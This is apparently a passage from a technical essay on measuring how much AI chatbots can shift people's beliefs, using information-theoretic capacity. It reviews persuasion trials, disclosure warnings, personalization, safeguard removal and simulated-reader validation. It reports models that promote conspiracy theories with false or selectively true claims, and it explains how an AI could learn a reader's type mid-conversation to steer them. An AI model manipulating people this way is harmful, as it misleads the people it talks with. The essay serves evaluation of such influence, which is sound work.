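In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and some saw the label along with the chatbot's aim and instructions. Average support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label, aim and instructions. The label alone probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

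*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced changes in belief by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%) without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. Adding a statement of which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

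*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a longer lesson and measured choices instead of attitudes. Some participants played the part of a language model in training in an interactive tutorial, while a control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or promoted particular hotels.

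The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045). If half of people would be persuaded without the tutorial, about 37% would be persuaded with it. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 49%.

Halving a small shift leaves only a quarter of the information, so the short warning's 48.1% reduction would leave about 27% of the bits (16% to 40% across its confidence interval). These conversions are rough because the chatbot trials, with and without warnings, measured changes from before to after a conversation, and people's answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. Comparing warned with unwarned people avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

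A model fitted to unwarned readers can stop being accurate well before everyone has had a warning. Let w be the share of readers who have learned to resist, and suppose that messages move them half as far. If the AI can't tell who they are, the average shift is 1 − w/2 of its original size, and the information falls to about (1 − w/2)² of the original:

| Share of readers who resist | Bits remaining | Overstatement by the old model |
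|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 81% | 23% |
| 50% | 56% | 78% |
| 100% | 25% | 300% |

An analyst who can accept an estimate up to 25% too high would therefore need new data once about a fifth of readers resist. A new law could cause such a change, but only if it affects what people know about the AI's aims. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. Judging by the British trial, that requirement alone wouldn't make an older model inaccurate, but a rule requiring chatbots to disclose their instructions to persuade probably would.

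Readers can also learn from their experience with the AI. Someone who discovers that a chatbot has been promoting a sponsor may distrust its next recommendation. A model based on first conversations would miss this, so using it for a series of a hundred conversations would overstate the AI's total influence. To avoid this, the response model has to include what readers have discovered so far, just as the trust models include an adviser's record. One sign of this problem is that the model's predictions fit new users but are too high for experienced ones.

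The trials don't show how long resistance lasts. People might stop noticing a disclosure that appears in every conversation, and the original model could then become accurate again. An AI might also find arguments that work better on people who know its aim, which the chatbot in the British trial had no chance to do. Because the best messages for warned readers may not have been tested, an analyst who simply cuts the old capacity to a quarter could underestimate the AI's influence.

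## Errors that make the AI look less influential than it is

One of the largest causes of underestimates is treating readers who respond differently as if they were all the same, as in the earlier example of contrarian diners. Suppose that message A moves half of all readers from 50% to 80% on a yes-or-no question and message B moves them to 20%, while the other half respond the opposite way. A model fitted to the pooled data again gives a capacity of zero, but an AI that knows which group each reader belongs to has a capacity of 0.278 bits.

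### Knowing the reader

Shannon found a way to calculate capacity when only the sender knows the state of the channel. The analyst lists every rule for choosing a message and treats each rule as if it were a message. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* calls this method the Shannon strategy. In the example there are four rules:

| Rule | Chance of yes, averaged over both groups |
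|---|---|
| Always send A | 50% |
| Always send B | 50% |
| Send A to the first group and B to the second | 80% |
| Send B to the first group and A to the second | 20% |

A pooled model covers only the rules "always A" and "always B". An AI that recognizes the groups can also use the rules with 80% and 20%. Choosing between those two gives 1 − h(0.8) = 0.278 bit, even for an observer who can't tell the groups apart.

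For this, the AI needs only one yes-or-no fact about each reader, not a detailed profile. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an agent reaches its highest possible empowerment once it can distinguish the situations in which its actions have different effects. If the AI has to guess this fact about each reader and is right 75% of the time, the message it picks works 65% of the time, which gives 0.066 bit, about a quarter of the full amount.

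An AI that starts out knowing nothing can learn the reader's group during the conversation. Suppose it tries to influence a new yes-or-no answer in each round, and the reader's group stays the same. In the first round, its choice of message conveys nothing. But the reader's answer lets it identify the group with 80% confidence, so its second message works 68% of the time. For an observer who has followed the conversation, the capacity grows with each round:

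| Round | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.181 |
| After many rounds | approaches 0.278 |

A trial that sends each reader a single message measures only the first round.

This learning works only if the reader's group persists between messages. *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* explains that past outcomes can reveal a channel's past states without revealing its present one. If the group were a mood that changed at random with each message, earlier answers wouldn't help the AI.

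Language models can already infer some useful facts about readers. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that they could identify people's political alignment from forum posts, and that combining predictions from several posts by the same user improved accuracy. Specific beliefs are harder to infer. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), models given people's demographics and some of their beliefs predicted the rest with only moderate accuracy, though they did better on religion, politics and science.

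### How much personalization helps

In political trials, knowing more about the reader has usually made an AI only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three ways to personalize conversations: adding a person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, training the model on personal data, and using such data to select the most persuasive replies. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation on average, and never more than 1 point. A model with a basic prompt shifted opinion by 8.34 points, so another 0.43 would raise the number of bits by about a tenth. Argyle (2025) likewise found no evidence that microtargeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

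Other studies found larger benefits from personalization. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another in which appeals tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better than untailored ones.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Capacity includes influence in both directions, so an AI could also reduce donations by deliberately sending mismatched appeals.

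Personalization may add little in politics because the same arguments move most people in the same direction. To see how participants in their conspiracy-theory experiments differed, Costello and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how much higher each person's belief in a theory would be after arguments for it than after arguments against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further, frequent users of AI moved less, and political identity made no reliable difference.

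If half of readers had the smaller gap and half the larger, calculating the bits separately for each half would give only about 15% more than pooling all the readers. The AI would gain nothing from telling the halves apart, because the same message would be best for both.

These trials may still understate the value of knowing the reader. A chatbot without personal data can learn about the person from what they write, so comparing it with a personalized chatbot measures only the value of the extra data. The benefit could also be larger for non-political topics, on which people may want opposite things, like the diners, some of whom cared only about price and others only about quality.

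### Messages that nobody tested

Even with accurate probabilities, a trial gives only a lower bound on capacity, because it can't include every message. A computer search that stops before finding the best solution also gives a lower bound, as *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains for empowerment.

Testing only fixed messages can miss much of an AI's influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Squaring 1.41 gives about 2, so a trial of fixed messages would find only about half the bits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies of AI persuasion use one-off tests, such as asking people to rate a single fixed message.

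The model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. Telling models to provide facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, which means about 62% more bits. Some prompts based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, so an analyst can't assume an expert's choice of strategy is the best one.

Selecting among replies helped a small model even more. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 candidates, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which more than doubles the bits.

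In all of these tests, one AI talked or wrote to one person about a political issue. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception, and concludes that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current AI systems are. A response model fitted to short political chats can't give reliable probabilities for most of these other kinds of influence.

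### Messages the AI isn't allowed to send

Rules about what an AI may say also change its capacity. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
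|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Removing the safeguards made no significant difference, but requiring accuracy cut the AI's power to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds. If the spread of ratings stayed the same, the choice between promoting a theory and leaving belief unchanged would carry about 85% fewer bits. The choice between arguing for the theory and arguing against it would carry only about 61% fewer, because the arguments against it stayed nearly as strong.

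The instruction worked partly by making the AI promote the theories less often. It did not promote them in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those conversations participants' belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did promote them, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

Even the 4.6 points may understate what an AI could do with accurate messages. Belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations. This isn't a fair comparison, because some theories may have more true facts in their favor, but it suggests that the instructed model may not have found the most persuasive accurate arguments.

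An analyst can also mistake a model's unwillingness to persuade for inability. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points, whereas it rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6. The drop doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would be unpersuasive if someone got around its refusals. An analyst can leave out the messages the model refused to write when assessing ordinary use, but has to include them when assessing what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

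### Outcomes that are too coarse

Recording an outcome in less detail can only lose information. If Z is a simplified version of the outcome Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), by the data processing inequality. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and two messages move the average slightly apart. An analyst who records only whether each rating is above a threshold keeps part of the information:

| Threshold | Readers above it | Share of bits kept |
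|---|---|---|
| The average | 50% | 64% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 44% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 2% | 13% |

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him on average, but the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. An analyst who recorded only vote plans would miss most of the change in feeling, because most committed voters are far from switching. Vote plans are still the right outcome to measure if the question is who will win the election.

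Mistakes in the records also make the AI look less influential, because they hide real differences between messages. If the analyst recorded 10% of diners' choices wrongly, the restaurant AI would appear to succeed 66% of the time instead of 70%, and its measured capacity would fall from 0.119 to 0.075 bit. Sampling noise has the opposite effect because it creates false differences between messages.

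Measuring a single outcome can also miss a message's effects on other outcomes. Costello and colleagues found that arguing about one conspiracy theory changed belief in others that the conversation hadn't covered. In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the AI increased petition signing and also made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organization behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity. Measuring several outcomes together gives at least as much information about the message as measuring any one of them.

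### Trials that end too soon

A short trial leaves out any influence that takes longer to develop. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can push a box around a grid. If the box is more steps away than the calculation covers, being able to push it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment.

A trial could similarly miss the effect of a habit of relying on a chatbot. Suppose new users follow its recommendations 60% of the time, but people who have used it for two years follow them 80% of the time. The chatbot's capacity per recommendation then grows from 0.029 to 0.278 bit, and a trial with new users would measure only the smaller figure.

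The evidence on whether people become dependent on AI is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-assessed dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward AI weakened. This result doesn't compare randomly assigned groups, so it doesn't show that using AI caused the increase.

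*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot or play word games each day. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group reported that they had continued their assigned activity, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

Some effects of repeated use appear within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model that had access to their survey answers or earlier conversations, while others used one with no personal information. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. A trial with one conversation per person would have missed this, although five days is too short to show whether a lasting habit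 forms.

An early message can also make the reader more receptive to a later one. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a single conversation promoting a conspiracy theory raised trust in generative AI by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. If trust makes people easier to persuade, the next conversation would have a larger effect.

Longer trials don't always find more influence. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion much less than one open conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects had faded when they surveyed people again months later. A short trial can therefore overstate an AI's lasting effect on an opinion while missing a habit that grows over time.

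### Readers who influence each other

People repeat what they read, so a trial that studies each reader separately can miss part of an AI's influence. Suppose an argument moves its readers by 2 points, and also hearing it from friends moves them by another point. A trial with strangers would measure 2 points. An AI that sent the argument to a whole town would move people by 3 points, or 2.25 times as many bits per reader. If participants in a trial know each other, the control group may hear the argument too, which makes the measured effect even smaller. Researchers can measure the whole effect by randomly assigning towns or groups of friends instead of individuals.

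*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated this kind of spread among language-model agents in networks of 18 to 42 accounts, based on real Twitter connections. When two persuaders competed, seeing their posts predicted changes in an agent's opinion, and posts passed on by other agents had a smaller but measurable influence. With a single persuader, fewer agents moved toward its position in the densest network (22% to 52%) than in the sparser ones (69% to 83%). The agents weren't people, and the researchers didn't randomize which posts each agent saw, so these figures can't go directly into a model of human readers.

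Whether people pass on a message may also depend on what it says. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, arguments against a conspiracy theory raised the proportion of participants who would share a post against it by 22.2 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, the proportion who would share a post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

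An analyst who tries to include these effects by adding up the capacities for individual readers can count the same influence twice. For two readers, the correct total is

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁),

where the last term includes only what the second reader's choice adds to the first's. Suppose one diner gets a recommendation and a friend always goes to the same restaurant. Each person's choice carries 0.119 bit about the recommendation, but the two choices together still carry only 0.119 bit. The number of bits doesn't grow even though the AI now moves twice as many people.

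The same problem arises when an AI sends everyone the same message. If ten diners get the same recommendation and each independently follows it 70% of the time, adding up their capacities gives 1.19 bits. But a choice between two recommendations can convey at most 1 bit, and the diners' ten choices together carry 0.68 bits. The sum would be correct if the AI chose separately for each diner and the diners didn't influence each other.

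### Trials with weaker models

Trials take time to run and publish, so an analyst may have to judge a new model from results for older ones. Those results can quickly become underestimates. Hackenburg and colleagues report that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but newer systems in their own experiments beat champion debaters. Some earlier research also found that AI was no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods, but the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested outperformed campaign advertisements.

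Adjusting for model size doesn't solve the problem. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that, across all the models it tested, a tenfold increase in training computation and model size was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. But it found no reliable relationship among models that AI companies had trained further for release. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points, although the researchers thought they were the same size. The later version's effect carries about 86% more bits, so even an updated model may need a new trial.

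### Claims that an AI can do little

Underestimates matter most when someone claims that an AI has little influence. To support that claim, a researcher has to rule out large differences in effect between any messages the AI could send, including messages suited to particular readers, whereas one pair of messages with a well-measured difference is enough to show that an AI can steer people. Overestimates are less of a problem for the claim, because if an estimate is small despite being too high, the AI's real influence is even smaller.

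Several modest underestimates can combine into a large one. Suppose an analyst tests fixed texts instead of conversations, uses a basic prompt instead of one that asks for facts, and records agreement as yes or no instead of as a rating. By the figures above, these choices keep about 50%, 62% and 64% of the bits, respectively. If their effects are independent, the analyst finds only about a fifth of the influence the model could have over those readers.

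Velez and colleagues' result for covert persuasion applies only to arguments about one economic policy, which the chatbot made only when the topic came up. A company citing it as evidence that its chatbot is harmless would also have to show that the chatbot wouldn't start openly persuasive conversations itself.

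## Testing the human model and reporting a range

A human response model can overstate or understate an AI's influence, so an analyst needs to test it before trusting its capacity estimate. A model can do well on the usual test, which counts how often it predicts people's answers correctly, and still give a badly wrong capacity.

Suppose half of all readers say yes to a question whichever of two messages they read, so the true capacity is zero. A simulated reader predicts 90% of individual answers correctly after each message. After message A, its only errors are predicting yes for people who said no. After message B, its only errors are predicting no for people who said yes. It therefore predicts 60% yes after A and 40% after B, which gives 0.029 bit of influence that doesn't exist. A second simulated reader with the same accuracy, but with errors split equally between the two directions,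 would correctly give zero.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors cause large biases when the errors depend on the variable under study, which here is the message. It cites a simulation in which predicted answers were 90% accurate. Treating those answers as real biased the analysis by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

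Reproducing known effects isn't enough either, because a simulator that predicts an effect for almost every message will score well on any list of messages known to work. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

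### Tests aimed at capacity

The cheapest tests can rule out a model before anyone pays for a large trial. One is a *placebo* test, which uses two messages that should have the same effect, such as two texts on an unrelated subject. The capacity between them should be close to zero. Moore and colleagues used this kind of control with human participants, who might discuss whether dogs are better than cats and then rate the claim that social media are making people stupid. The analyst should judge any difference by its size rather than its statistical significance, because enough simulated runs will make even a negligible difference significant.

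A related test uses *trivial* messages, which state a claim without giving any reason to believe it. Moore and colleagues' prompted readers failed this test when bare repetition moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. Repetition may also affect people, so the best comparison is with people who read the same bare assertions.

The model also has to predict how new people will respond and how people will respond to new messages, which are separate tests. A model that has memorized the average effect of 50 messages can predict how new people will respond to those 50 but be unable to predict responses to a 51st. The analyst should therefore set aside some messages, with all the responses to them, before fitting the model. This may not be enough for a language model, because its training data may already include published experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing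 language models with people, only one of which tested a model on new scenarios against human forecasters.

They also describe a method that works even if the model has memorized some of the material. The analyst first defines a complete list of messages, for instance all 500 combinations of ten openings, ten arguments and five endings. People then respond to a random sample from the list. The analyst uses half of the sample to choose the best prompt for the simulator and the other half to measure its accuracy. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the whole list, within a margin of error, but not to texts outside it. It is also an average, whereas the capacity depends on the most extreme messages.

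Next, the analyst should compare the spread of human and simulated responses to the same message. For ratings, the ratio to check is the gap between two messages divided by the standard deviation. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report it for 12 classic experiments, each of which compares two versions of a question. The bits below assume that responses follow bell curves and that each version is equally common:

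| Experiment | Gap for people (standard deviations) | Gap for digital twins | Bits for people | Bits for twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Base rate | 0.851 | 3.846 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Anchoring | 0.925 | 0.119 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Sunk cost | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The twins' estimate of the information was fairly close to the human one for framing, but about seven times too high for base rates and almost fifty times too low for anchoring. For sunk costs, their estimate was only about twice the human one, even though the effect went in the opposite direction. Capacity doesn't measure an effect's direction, so the analyst has to check that separately.

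### Retesting the strongest messages

The most important test is to retest the messages that the model rates strongest, because a search tends to select messages the model overrates. After the search, the analyst settles on the messages that should move people furthest in each direction and randomly assigns them to people whose answers were not used to fit the model. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their steering policy on new people in this way.

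A retest is more informative if it also includes some ordinary messages chosen at random. If the predictions hold for those but fail for the strongest messages, the search has probably exploited the model's mistakes. If all the measured effects are smaller than predicted by about the same proportion, the model overestimates uniformly, and multiplying its predictions by a constant may be enough to correct them.

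Retesting several messages and reporting only the best result again gives an estimate that is slightly too high on average. If five equally good messages each go to 1,000 people and about half of them say yes, the highest observed rate will be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. Testing the winner on a new sample removes this bias.

In this approach, which Hullman and colleagues call *simulate-then-validate*, the simulator only suggests messages, and the evidence comes from people. They warn that even the suggestions may be rough. In one set of simulated social situations they cite, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Persuasive messages on the same side of an issue often differ by only a few points, so the message the simulator ranks highest may not be the best available.

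### Correcting simulated responses with a human sample

An analyst can also use a small human sample to correct a large number of simulated responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to surveys and writes the estimate of an average as

θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

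The first term is the average prediction f for N simulated readers, whose characteristics are X̃. The second is the simulator's average error on n real people, whose characteristics X and answers Y are known.

Suppose a simulator predicts that 80% of 10,000 simulated readers will accept an offer after reading a message. In a trial with 500 people, 62% accept, but the simulator predicts 79% for those same people. The corrected estimate is 80 + (62 − 79) = 63%.

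Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method's confidence intervals are valid even if the simulator is inaccurate. The proof assumes that the real and simulated readers come from the same population and that the analyst hasn't used the 500 answers to train or tune the simulator.

A valid interval can still be wide. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with poor predictions, the original method can be less precise than the human data alone. Its solution is to give the simulator an adjustable weight λ:

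θ = (human average) − λ · (average prediction for those people − average prediction for all simulated readers).

A weight of 0 leaves out the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 62 − 0.5 × (79 − 80) = 62.5%. The analyst picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

### When digital twins can replace people

How much precision the simulator adds depends on whether it can tell apart people who read the same message. Wang and colleagues give the largest possible reduction in variance as

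ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real answers. For a comparison of two messages, the analyst calculates ρ after subtracting each message's average, so a twin gets no credit for predicting the average effect of a message. With unlimited simulated readers, the reduction is ρ².

The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. For framing it was 0.003, even though the twins had reproduced the average effect fairly well. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Even that correlation would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%. By comparison, asking people for their opinion before the conversation would remove 88% of the variance in *The AI's Poker Face*. The tasks differ, but an analyst may need far fewer participants by asking one question beforehand than by using a twin built from 500 answers.

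Wang and colleagues define *statistical substitutability* as the extent to which a twin's predictions can reduce the number of people a study needs without making its conclusions less valid or less precise. If a study needs N₀ people and has only n, unlimited twins can make up for the missing people only if

ρ² > 1 − n/N₀.

Replacing 10% of participants therefore requires a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half requires one above 0.71. When Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the human answers from the 12 experiments, the twins never made up for the loss in 500 repetitions of each experiment at its original size.

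The next test used a subject that should have suited twins better: how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The answers depend on a person's own party, so the model had relevant information. The best of six models reduced variance by 6.9%. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

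Human data were much better at correcting the twins' averages. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how far each party misjudged the other were off by 46.6 points on average. Correcting them with 25 human responses reduced the average error to 15.0 points, and using 500 reduced it to 3.5. But an analyst with 500 human responses already has a reasonable estimate without the twins. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to correct a simulator would be just as happy using those data alone.

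To show that twins can replace some human measurement, a researcher should choose the quantity to estimate before evaluating the twins, then test them on an independent human sample. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how many human answers were used to choose the simulator, correct it and confirm the result, because all of them count toward the human data the method requires. The report should also include the number of simulated responses, how often the confidence intervals contain the true value, and the gain in precision.

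The correction leaves two problems in capacity estimates. First, it applies to messages that people have read, and the simulator's error may differ for a message found by searching. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they applied corrections from one group of people to another. With one version of Llama 4 Scout, the correction increased the distance to the original human results from 32.9 to 36.6 points. Second, the correction doesn't remove sampling noise, which still makes the computed capacity too high on average.

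### A lower bound from a fresh trial

To find a lower bound on influence, the analyst chooses two messages in advance, tests them on new people, and computes a 95% confidence interval for D, the difference between the messages' response rates. The analyst then converts both ends of the interval to bits. The low end is the lower bound, or zero if the interval includes zero, though the real influence may be larger.

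Fixing the messages in advance keeps the bias from noise small. By the correction formula given earlier, testing two messages on 1,000 readers each, with a yes-or-no outcome, adds about 0.0004 bit to the estimate. This matters little if the estimate is 0.02 bit, but it is about four times as large as an estimate of 0.0001 bit.

### An upper bound from the models the data allow

For an upper bound, the analyst has to consider every response table that is compatible with the data and take the largest capacity among them. If 𝒲 is the set of those tables, W is one of them and p is a mix of messages, then

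upper bound = max over W in 𝒲 of [max over p of I(p, W)].

Suppose a trial estimates response rates of 62% and 50% for two messages, and each estimate could be off by up to 5 points. The true rates could be as close as 57% and 55%, which gives 0.0003 bit, or as far apart as 67% and 45%, which gives an upper bound of 0.036 bit.

Messages that nobody has tested are harder to include, because without further assumptions they could have any effect at all. The analyst has to argue for some limit on how far a message can move people. Egger and colleagues use a formula for capacity that shows what such a limit would imply:

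C = min over q of [max over x of D(W_x ‖ q)].

Here W_x is the row for message x, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and q is any set of outcome probabilities. Since the capacity C is the minimum over q, every choice of q gives an upper bound on C. If the analyst can defend the claim that every available message leaves the response rate between 40% and 60%, setting q to 50/50 gives a capacity of at most 0.029 bit, however many messages the AI can choose from.

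The *compound-channel capacity* sounds like a solution to the same problem, but it answers a different question. It is the rate that a sender can guarantee with a single fixed strategy, without knowing which of several possible channels it faces:

compound capacity = max over p of [min over W in 𝒲 of I(p, W)].

*A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (2016) defines compound capacity by requiring the chance of an error to become arbitrarily small across all the possible channels at once. *Capacity of Compound MIMO Gaussian Channels with Additive Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes compound capacity from the smallest capacity of any channel in the set, which a sender can reach only if it knows which channel it is using.

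In the earlier example, some diners respond only to arguments about price and others only to arguments about quality. If everyone in a town is the same type but the analyst doesn't know which, the capacity is 1 bit either way, because an AI that knows the type can use only arguments that work. An AI that has to fix its mix of messages without knowing the type does best by splitting them evenly between price and quality, which guarantees 0.5 bit. The compound capacity is therefore half of what the AI could achieve after learning the town's type. This figure suits a designer who needs a system to work everywhere without adjustment, but a regulator who used it as an upper bound would underestimate the AI's influence.

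### How far a small error can change the capacity

A general formula gives an upper limit on how much an error in the response table can change the capacity. The formula expresses errors as *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the size of the error in the probability of yes.

If two sets of probabilities for k outcomes differ by at most e in total variation, and e is no more than 1 − 1/k, their entropies differ by at most

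h(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

*Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) describes this as a standard inequality and extends it to mutual information by adding up the limits for the separate entropies. If every row of the table is within e of the truth, then so is their average, so H(Y) and H(Y|X), whose difference is the mutual information, can each be wrong by at most the amount above. For every mix of messages, the mutual information is therefore wrong by at most

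2[h(e) + e log₂(k − 1)].

The same limit applies to the error in the capacity. If two tables differ by at most c bits for every mix, the best mix for either table gives at least that table's capacity minus c on the other, so their capacities differ by at most c bits. *Continuity of quantum channel capacities* (2008) proves this step for quantum channels, and the same argument works here.

With two outcomes and e = 0.05, the limit is 2h(0.05) = 0.57 bit, which is too loose to be useful for most persuasion. If two messages both leave readers split 50/50 and the model is off by 5 points in opposite directions, the real error is only 0.0072 bit, about an eightieth of the limit. The limit is loose because it must also hold for probabilities near 0 and 1, where entropy changes fastest. Moving a probability from 0 to 5% changes the entropy by 0.286 bit, but moving it from 50% to 55% changes it by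 only 0.0072. To lower the limit to 0.01 bit, the analyst would have to know each response rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, which would require testing each message on roughly six million readers.

*Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) gets a tighter limit on the change in entropy by also using the largest error in any single probability. With two outcomes, that error equals the total variation, so the improvement doesn't help for yes-or-no questions.

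The formula is more useful when the capacity is large. If an AI asks people to type one of 512 code words and each row of the table is within 0.01 of the truth, the estimated capacity is wrong by at most 0.34 bit out of about 9.

For small effects, searching the compatible tables directly is better, as in the 0.036-bit example. For two messages, there is also a quick upper limit. If their outcome probabilities differ by D in total variation, we can describe the readers as if a share 1 − D would do the same thing after either message. Even an observer who knew which readers those were would learn nothing from them about which message was sent, and at most 1 bit from each of the others, so the capacity is at most D bits. *Grover search and the no-signaling principle* proves a looser limit, D − D log₂ D. With a gap of 12 points, the two limits are 0.12 and 0.49 bit, while the actual capacity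 is about 0.01 bit when response rates are near 50%.

### Ceilings that need no response model

Some limits hold whatever people are like. With k possible outcomes, the limit is log₂ k bits, or 1 bit for a yes-or-no decision.

The length of the text sets another limit. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), ordinary English carries about 1 bit per character because much of it is predictable. At five characters per word, a 200-word message could carry about 1,000 bits. An AI free to send nonsense could send up to 4.75 bits per character using 26 letters and a space.

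Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behavior as a whole carries about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist produces two words, or ten characters, per second. At 10 bits per second, a person's behavior during a 14-minute conversation could carry at most 8,400 bits about what an AI had written.

Researchers disagree about how widely the estimate applies. Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but says including activities such as walking could give much higher rates.

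Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts only differences that change the result of a task, so it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. Jiang adds that the measurements leave open whether people have a faster internal stream of thought that their behavior doesn't reveal. This matters if the outcome is what a reader thinks rather than does. The estimate is a typical value, not a proven maximum, since Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

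The dispute makes no difference to most studies of persuasion. A vote at the end of the conversation carries at most 1 bit, whether the conversation could carry 8,400 bits or five times as many. The rate of human behavior matters when the outcome has very many possibilities, such as everything a person types while following an AI's instructions.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI assistant on a city's website can send eligible residents either a neutral description of a free home energy check or a message encouraging them to book one. The assistant has no information about individual residents. The outcome is whether a resident books within a week.

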